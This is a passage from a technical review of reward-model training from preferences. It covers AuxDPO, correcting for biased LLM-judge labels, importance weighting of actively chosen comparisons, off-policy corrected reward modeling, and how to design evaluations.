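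Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with fitting a separate reward model first, but they assume that the reward model learns the true rewards. A reward model too small to represent them makes the same weighted compromise. Sampling all pairs equally doesn't guarantee that such a model ranks responses correctly. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward function linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second and the training data include every annotator's choice on every pair.

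As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not alter the ideal language model, at least near the starting point. The numbers account for the part of the true reward that the network can't express, so in theory the pair frequencies no longer affect the result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of questions in a broad knowledge test correctly before training on general preference data, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. These experiments did not vary the pair frequencies, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the sensitivity to them.

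### When the labels come from a biased judge

Language models used as judges provide cheap labels but make systematic errors, and actively selecting the comparisons can make otherwise harmless errors harmful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for a reward that is linear in the features of a response.

For a comparison $z$, let $X(z)$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $\theta$ be the reward parameters. People prefer the first response with probability $p^*(z) = \sigma(X(z)^\top\theta^*)$, and the judge prefers it with probability $q(z)$. The judge's error is $\delta(z) = q(z) - p^*(z)$. If a developer treats the judge's labels as human ones, training on comparisons from a distribution $\xi$ solves

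$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\big(q(Z) - \sigma(X(Z)^\top\theta)\big)\,X(Z)\big] = 0.$$

At the human parameters $\theta^*$, the left-hand side equals $b_\xi = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\delta(Z)X(Z)]$. Training therefore recovers $\theta^*$ only if the errors, multiplied by the features, average to zero. Suppose they do so under a reference distribution $\nu$, such as random pairs from the pool. The active learner changes the frequency of each comparison by a factor $\omega(z) = \xi(z)/\nu(z)$, and so

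$$b_\xi = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\omega\,\delta X] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\delta X]}_{b_\nu} + \mathbb{E}_\nu[(\omega - 1)\,\delta X].$$

The first term is zero by assumption. The second is not, unless the change in frequency happens to be unrelated to $\delta X$.

For example, suppose detail is the only feature, and the first response in every pair is one unit more detailed. People are indifferent to detail, so $\theta^* = 0$. The judge picks the more detailed response 70% of the time on factual prompts and 30% of the time on creative ones. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the errors of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, and the learned reward for detail is zero. If the learner takes 80% of its comparisons from factual prompts, the judge picks the more detailed response 62% of the time overall, and the learned reward for detail is 0.49. Checking the judge against people on random pairs would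 have shown no average preference for detail.

Du and colleagues estimate the judge's bias together with the human reward. They model the judge's log odds as $X^\top\theta + W^\top a$, where $W$ describes how the judge tends to deviate and $a$ gives the size of the deviations. A smaller set of human labels, which depend on $\theta$ alone, helps separate $\theta$ from $a$. In the example, $W$ is +1 for factual prompts and −1 for creative ones. The joint fit recovers $\theta = 0$ from either mix of prompts.

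The mix still affects precision, because some comparisons can't distinguish human preferences from judge bias. If every prompt were factual, a judge that favoured detail would look exactly like people who favoured it. Let $A$ be the apparent information about the human reward, $D$ the information about the bias, and $C$ the overlap between them. The information that remains after allowing for the bias is

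$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top.$$

In the example, $C$ is zero with equal numbers of each type of prompt, so there is no loss. With 80% factual prompts, the loss is 36%. The matrix $C$ also measures how much a small change in the judge's bias would shift $b_\xi$, so a design that reduces the overlap also makes $b_\xi$ less sensitive to that bias.

Their selection method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, chooses comparisons that make $I_{\text{eff}}$ large. It puts the most emphasis on the reward errors that would most change the resulting language model. The method first gives each candidate comparison a fractional weight, which makes the problem convex. It then rounds the weights to select a set of comparisons and improves the set by swapping candidates.

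Du and colleagues tested the method on 49,635 archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges. They used budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each setting on 15 random splits of the data. Their main measure, proxy policy regret, is the calculated shortfall of the policy that the learned reward implies, compared with a reference reward fitted to separate human votes. All the selection rules in the table used the same joint fit.

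| Selection rule | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Apparent information ($A$) | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Standard optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The reported 29.1% reduction in calculated regret is relative to a rule that differs only in using $A$ in place of $I_{\text{eff}}$, so it isolates the value of allowing for judge bias when selecting pairs. The reduction was 18.9% relative to the standard optimal design, which reduces overall uncertainty about the parameters. Choosing the most uncertain pairs did much worse than choosing at random, and worse even than adding no labels. The differences in accuracy are tiny, so the gain is in calculated regret and not in predicting individual votes.

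The method also needs a good description of the judge's errors. On Chatbot Arena, it learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. These comparisons are not counted in the budgets, and there are almost 17 times as many of them as the largest human budget allows. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, the simpler rule based on $A$ had lower regret than the adjusted rule when historical data were scarce. The two rules were about equal with 960 historical examples, and the adjusted rule had lower regret with 1,920.

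## Should training on chosen comparisons be reweighted?

In the three-group example, inverse-frequency weights restored the tie because the data contained only three pairs, in known proportions. Counting doesn't work in a pool of 280,000 pairs, where a learner labels most of its chosen pairs only once, so the counts don't show which pairs it favoured. The learner has to record the selection probabilities as it chooses.

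### Building the weights

A learner usually chooses a comparison in two steps, a prompt $x$ and then two responses $a$ and $b$ to it. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of choosing the prompt and $q(a,b\mid x)$ the probability of choosing the pair once the prompt is fixed. Let $p$ describe the population that the developer cares about. The importance weight is then

$$w = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times \frac{p(a,b\mid x)}{q(a,b\mid x)},$$

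and training minimises the weighted Bradley-Terry loss

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\log\sigma\big(s(x_i,y_{c,i}) - s(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

Suppose the target is an even mix of the 280,000 pairs. If the learner is five times as likely as a uniform draw to pick a certain prompt, and four times as likely to pick a certain pair for it, that comparison gets a weight of 1/20. If both probabilities are half the uniform ones, the weight is 4. Both probabilities must stay above zero, which the learner can ensure by making some draws uniform. If it makes a fifth of the prompt draws uniform and, separately, a fifth of the pair draws, weights can reach 25 because the two factors multiply. If it instead decides once per comparison, with probability 1/5, to draw both the prompt and the pair uniformly, no weight exceeds 5. It must then record the total probability of drawing that comparison, either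 uniformly or by its own selection rule.

Not every selection step's probability needs to be recorded. A learner that labels one pair for every prompt needs only the second factor. Uniform random sampling also leaves the weights unchanged. For example, in each round Shen and colleagues draw 500 random prompts with ten responses each, which makes 22,500 pairs, and score a random 20,000 of them. The selection probabilities within those 20,000 would be enough, because the subset already represents the pool. If the learner removes labelled pairs from the pool, LURE's weights replace the plain inverse probabilities.

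### Why the usual selection rules leave nothing to weight by

Shen and colleagues then label the best-scoring batch, as most active preference learners do. Under this rule, a pair's selection probability is 1 or 0. The random subset hardly helps, because it omits only 2,500 of the 22,500 pairs. With a batch of 500 and a rule that scores pairs one at a time, a pair outside the top 3,000 can never be chosen in that round. No weight can represent these pairs, because they never enter the data.

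The same problem can arise at the level of prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that keeps the prompts on which the language model's answers are most uncertain, then labels the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Choosing the pairs at random instead would not allow importance weighting to correct the bias, because prompts with predictable answers would still have no chance of being selected.

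Small changes would make these rules usable with reweighting. Sampling from a softmax over the scores gives every pair a known, positive probability of being chosen. Shen and colleagues mention a related option, sampling pairs in proportion to their scores when all the scores are positive.

Other selection rules are already random, but nobody records how likely each pair was to be chosen. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that draws two plausible sets of rewards from the reward model's uncertainty, then pairs the response that scores highest in one set with the response that scores lowest in the other. A developer could estimate each pair's probability by repeating this draw many times, but would still need some uniform draws to cover pairs that never came up.

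### Which population should the weights restore?

The formula for $w$ doesn't specify the target $p$. The choice of $p$ matters whenever the reward model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, because $p$ then determines which errors count most.

The original pool is the easiest target for reweighting because the weights depend only on the learner's own records, which can be exact. But reweighting to the pool also restores all its faults, including near-copies and prompts that no user would send.

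Another candidate is the set of responses the language model now produces. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Suppose the original model gives short answers 80% of the time and detailed ones 20%, and the adjusted model reverses these shares. A pair of short answers then gets a weight of 1/16, a mixed pair a weight of 1, and a pair of detailed answers a weight of 16. By the usual measure, 1,000 comparisons weighted this way have an effective sample size of about 95. The figure would be about 308 for 1,000 single answers. It is lower for comparisons because multiplying the two answers' weights makes the weights more uneven.

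The developer may care most about the prompts that arrive after release. Nobody knows their distribution beforehand, and poorly estimated weights can be worse than none, as in the simulation by Thomas and colleagues. Weights seem easier to estimate for broad categories than for individual prompts. If programming questions make up 10% of the pool and are expected to make up 30% of use, a weight of 3 on those prompts is a reasonable approximation. The choice of weights also depends on how the reward model will be used. A developer who generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward needs the model to compare the best few accurately, and an even mix of random pairs contains hardly any pairs of top responses.

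Strict weighting can also discard useful labels. Shen and colleagues let annotators compare responses to different prompts, and in most cases the reward models then learned more from each label. If the target distribution contains only pairs of responses to the same prompt, each of these comparisons gets a weight of zero. That would be wasteful if the Bradley-Terry model is roughly right across prompts.

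### A correction for choosing between language models

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) describes a method for sending each prompt to the language model that will answer it best. The method keeps the choice of target separate from the choice of pairs. The learner receives random prompts and decides which two models to compare on each. It selects a pair with probability proportional to $\hat m(1-\hat m)$, where $\hat m$ is the estimated chance that the first model wins. If the estimates for three pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the selection probabilities are 42%, 42% and 15%. The learner also keeps every $\hat m$ away from 0 and 1. With limits of 5% and 95%, for instance, no pair would need a weight above about 5.3 to restore an even mix.

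The scores $\theta$ for a given prompt then solve

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\rho_{ab}\,\big[\sigma(\theta_a-\theta_b)-\hat m_{ab}\big]=0 \quad\text{for each model } a.$$

This is the earlier equation for fitted rewards, except that the developer sets the share $\rho_{ab}$ of each pair instead of using the share that the learner happened to sample. In the three-group example, equal values of $\rho$ give a tie even if the learner samples the pairs in the ratio 8:1:1, as long as the estimated win rates are correct.

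To allow for errors in those estimates, Roy and colleagues add a correction based on the difference between each observed outcome and its $\hat m$, divided by the pair's selection probability, as in active statistical inference. They prove that if the estimated win rates improve fast enough, the shortfall of the chosen routing rule after $T$ comparisons shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate. They report that their approach identified the best language models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling.

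This is close to the correction a reward model would need, but the setting is easier because a router chooses from a fixed list of language models, and the same two can be compared many times. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen. To use the same method for a reward model, a developer would need a second model that predicts the outcome of any comparison without assuming that each response has a single score.

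### Weighting towards a changing language model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weights to neural reward models, though not to correct for active selection. Their pairs are random samples from the original language model, $\pi_1$. As reinforcement learning turns it into a new model $\pi_i$, they retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the weight

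$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a\mid x)\,\pi_i(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)}.$$

Reweighting needs no new responses or labels. The argument for it is that when the reward model is misspecified, the version that fits the original responses best may not fit the new responses best.

A small demonstration supports the argument. The "responses" are points in a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too few to fit the true reward. With ordinary training, the policy improved at first, then stopped improving as the reward model became inaccurate in the region the policy had reached. Retraining with full importance weights made the reward model accurate there again, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

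Language models make such weights unmanageable. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so if each token in two 50-token summaries becomes 5% more likely, the weight is already about 130. Ackermann and colleagues therefore replace $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can never exceed 10, and the exponent brings it close to 1. The largest possible weight is 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.99. Ackermann and colleagues describe this exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean over the 106 tokens of their chatbot responses, but that would need an exponent closer to 0.01.

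The language-model results are nonetheless good. When a one-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, 62.9% beat a reference summary after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 73.6% did after two rounds of weighted retraining, averaged over three runs. The judge was a larger reward model that had also supplied the training labels. When GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, supplied both the labels and the judgements, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three to four points. The extra retraining lengthened a typical run from 549 to 653 minutes.

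The weights probably caused little of this. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that after each round it measures distance from the latest model instead of the original one. The table separates some of these changes, with one run per row.

| Training method | Summaries that beat the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
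| Restarting the optimiser and its value estimates | 60.0% |
| New penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one weighted retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two weighted retrainings | 71.7% |

The new penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Repeated runs of the main experiment had a standard deviation of two to three points, so the remaining 4.2 points may be partly chance. The table also lacks a reward model retrained in the same way with equal weights. In another set of runs, exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave between 70.0% and 74.4%, without a clear trend. Including an exponent of zero, which makes all weights equal, would have shown whether weighting contributed anything. The demonstration with four hidden units is better evidence for importance weighting than the language-model experiments.

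The weights must also have the right denominator. Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier variant of DPO, weights each pair by the new model's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the original model gave every response the same probability. In their results, Weighted Preference Optimization did better than DPO in only three of six settings, though they describe it as a consistent improvement. The denominator is harder to compute when the data come from several sources. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, collect responses from 30 language models, so a developer would need to know how likely that whole mixture was to produce each response.

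### What the active selection studies can tell

Active preference learners are usually trained without importance weights. Zhao and Jun (2026) do this in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, where they train a single linear layer on the features of a frozen language model. Zhou and Biyik (2026) do the same in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, where they train small reward networks for simulated robots on only 60 comparisons per task. The table summarises five studies, all of which give every label the same weight.

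| Study | Comparisons chosen | Model trained on them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Best-scoring batch | Small network on fixed text features | 500 responses to each of 2,000 separate prompts |
| Zhao and Jun | Best-scoring batch | Linear layer on frozen features | Random held-out pairs, and choosing the best of eight responses |
| Zhou and Biyik | Most informative pair, one at a time | Small network | Held-out pairs |
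| Melikidze and colleagues | One pair for every prompt | Reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model | RewardBench 2, an outside benchmark |
| Oh and colleagues | Best-scoring prompts, then pairs | The language model itself, through DPO | Win rate against the starting model |

Results vary, but Shen and colleagues had the most success with D-optimal design, which chooses comparisons that together reveal the most about the last layer's parameters. It ranked responses better than the alternatives and varied less between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining improved it further.

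Zhao and Jun observe that a large uncertainty doesn't matter if the sign of the reward difference is already clear. Their rule scores each pair by the uncertainty of the difference minus its estimated size. In a constructed problem with $d$ unrelated comparisons, one of which has a small reward difference $\varepsilon$, the rule reduces the number of labels needed from the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ to $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. On human preference data, the rule produced more accurate reward models than five others, including random selection.

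Their theory assumes a correct preference model, so there would be no long-run bias for weights to remove. Adaptive data cause a different problem for the theory, because its confidence bound requires labels that did not influence the choice of pairs. The theoretical version of the algorithm therefore finishes by collecting fresh labels for every pair it has chosen. These labels make the bound valid and roughly double the labelling after the initial phase, but the final data still contain the same skewed mix of pairs.

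Melikidze and colleagues instead favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their two rules scored 0.602 and 0.629 on RewardBench 2, against 0.568 for random pairs. Two established rules that tend to pair strong responses with each other scored only 0.514 and 0.520. Choosing near-ties and choosing large gaps can therefore both beat random selection, in different settings. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the two approaches may well lead to different reward functions, but neither study measures whether they do.

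Oh and colleagues found that active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some collapses in general benchmark scores. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score on these benchmarks by about 10 points, with very large variation between runs, whereas active selection left the score almost unchanged.

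None of these results tests the correction. Suppose better pairs would reduce a reward model's error from 10 to 7, but the skewed sample adds 2. Active selection then ends at 9 and beats random selection. Weighting might remove the 2 and lower the error to 7, or it might remove the 2 but add 4 through higher variance, raising the error to 11. An error of 9 is compatible with either outcome. If active selection fails to beat random selection, the result is just as ambiguous, because the skew may have cancelled a real gain or there may have been no gain.

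The source of the labels makes these studies even less informative about weighting. Shen and colleagues use a larger reward model in place of annotators, and Melikidze and colleagues use a language model that scores each response separately. Preferences that come from a single score per response never form a cycle, so the conflict in the three-group example cannot arise. Zhou and Biyik generate most of their labels from the Bradley-Terry model. When they used labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods they compared predicted the preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. The choice of pairs should also matter most when human annotators disagree.

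### Small reward layers and fully trained models

Whether the weights matter depends on how much of the network is trained and how often each response appears. If every response occurs in just one comparison, as when a learner labels a single pair per prompt, the labels don't conflict, and a sufficiently flexible reward model can score each winner above its loser. Long training should then make the weights' effect fade. If several comparisons share a response, their labels can form a cycle, and if they do, the weights continue to matter.

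A linear layer on frozen features has to compromise between comparisons much sooner, because similar responses share the same few parameters. Stromberg and colleagues found that weights still work for last-layer classifiers, which are similar. But a linear layer can usually fit every comparison while there are fewer comparisons than features, so weights may have little lasting effect early in an active learning run and more later on.

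The length of training probably determines whether importance weights affect a fully trained reward model. Developers usually stop fine-tuning before the weights lose their effect, so weighting could make the model better or worse. These expectations come from experiments on classifiers. They seem likely to apply to reward models too, since a comparison is a two-class example, but the studies above did not test them on actively chosen comparisons.

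### The experiment that would settle it

None of the five active selection studies compares weighted and unweighted training on the same chosen comparisons. Such a test would be fairly simple. A learner would choose pairs at random from a softmax of its scores, mixed with some uniform draws, and record every probability. People would label the pairs, and several comparisons would share responses so that real conflicts could appear. Researchers would then train four kinds of reward model with the same number of labels:

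- one on the chosen comparisons without weights;
- one on the same comparisons with importance weights;
- one on the same comparisons with those weights shuffled at random;
- one on uniformly sampled comparisons.

The shuffled weights vary as much as the real ones but correct nothing. If they do as much damage as the real weights, the extra variance is the likely cause. If the real weights do better than the shuffled ones but no better than equal weights, the correction works but the added variance cancels the benefit. Running the experiment with both a frozen network and a fully trained one, and recording results throughout training, would show where the weights lose their effect. The experiment should also include pairs on which annotators disagree to different degrees, because if the argument for weighting is right, weighting should help more where a single score fits people's choices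 badly.

The test set has to be large, since the differences may be small. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 test labels measure the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point. With 10,000 labels, this falls to 0.3 points. At $0.67 a label, the larger set costs $6,700. Several training runs would still be needed, because more test labels do not reduce the variation between runs.

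### Testing on chosen pairs

A developer who doesn't weight the training loss still has to test the reward model on the right population. Testing on actively chosen comparisons can rank two reward models in the wrong order, for example when 80% of the pairs in the pool are clear and 20% are close, but half of the chosen pairs are close.

| | Accuracy on clear pairs | Accuracy on close pairs | Accuracy on chosen pairs | Accuracy on the pool |
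|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 78% | 62% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Reward model B | 82% | 55% | 68.5% | 76.6% |

The chosen pairs favour A, although B is more accurate on the pool. Weighting clear pairs by 1.6 and close pairs by 0.4 recovers the last column. With these weights, 1,000 chosen labels have an effective sample size of about 735.

Weighted evaluation requires test labels that the reward model has not learned from, directly or indirectly. The developer should therefore reserve the test prompts before active learning starts, so that their responses and labels never reach the learner. Setting aside some of the chosen comparisons at the end is not enough if earlier rounds used their labels to decide what to label next.

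At that point it is simpler to draw the test pairs at random. Random pairs need no weights or recorded probabilities, and they remain valid for any reward model the developer trains later. If the reward model's accuracy is about 75%, 1,000 random pairs give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points and cost about $670. Weighted evaluation is more attractive when labels cost much more, for example when the annotators are doctors, or when the developer already holds chosen comparisons that have recorded probabilities and were not used in training.

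A random set represents only the population it came from. Pairs of responses from the original language model therefore provide little evidence of how well the reward model judges responses after reinforcement learning has changed the language model. A developer can generate new responses from the adjusted model and have people compare a random sample of them. This tests the reward model on the kind of responses it now scores, and avoids the enormous weights that the old comparisons would need.
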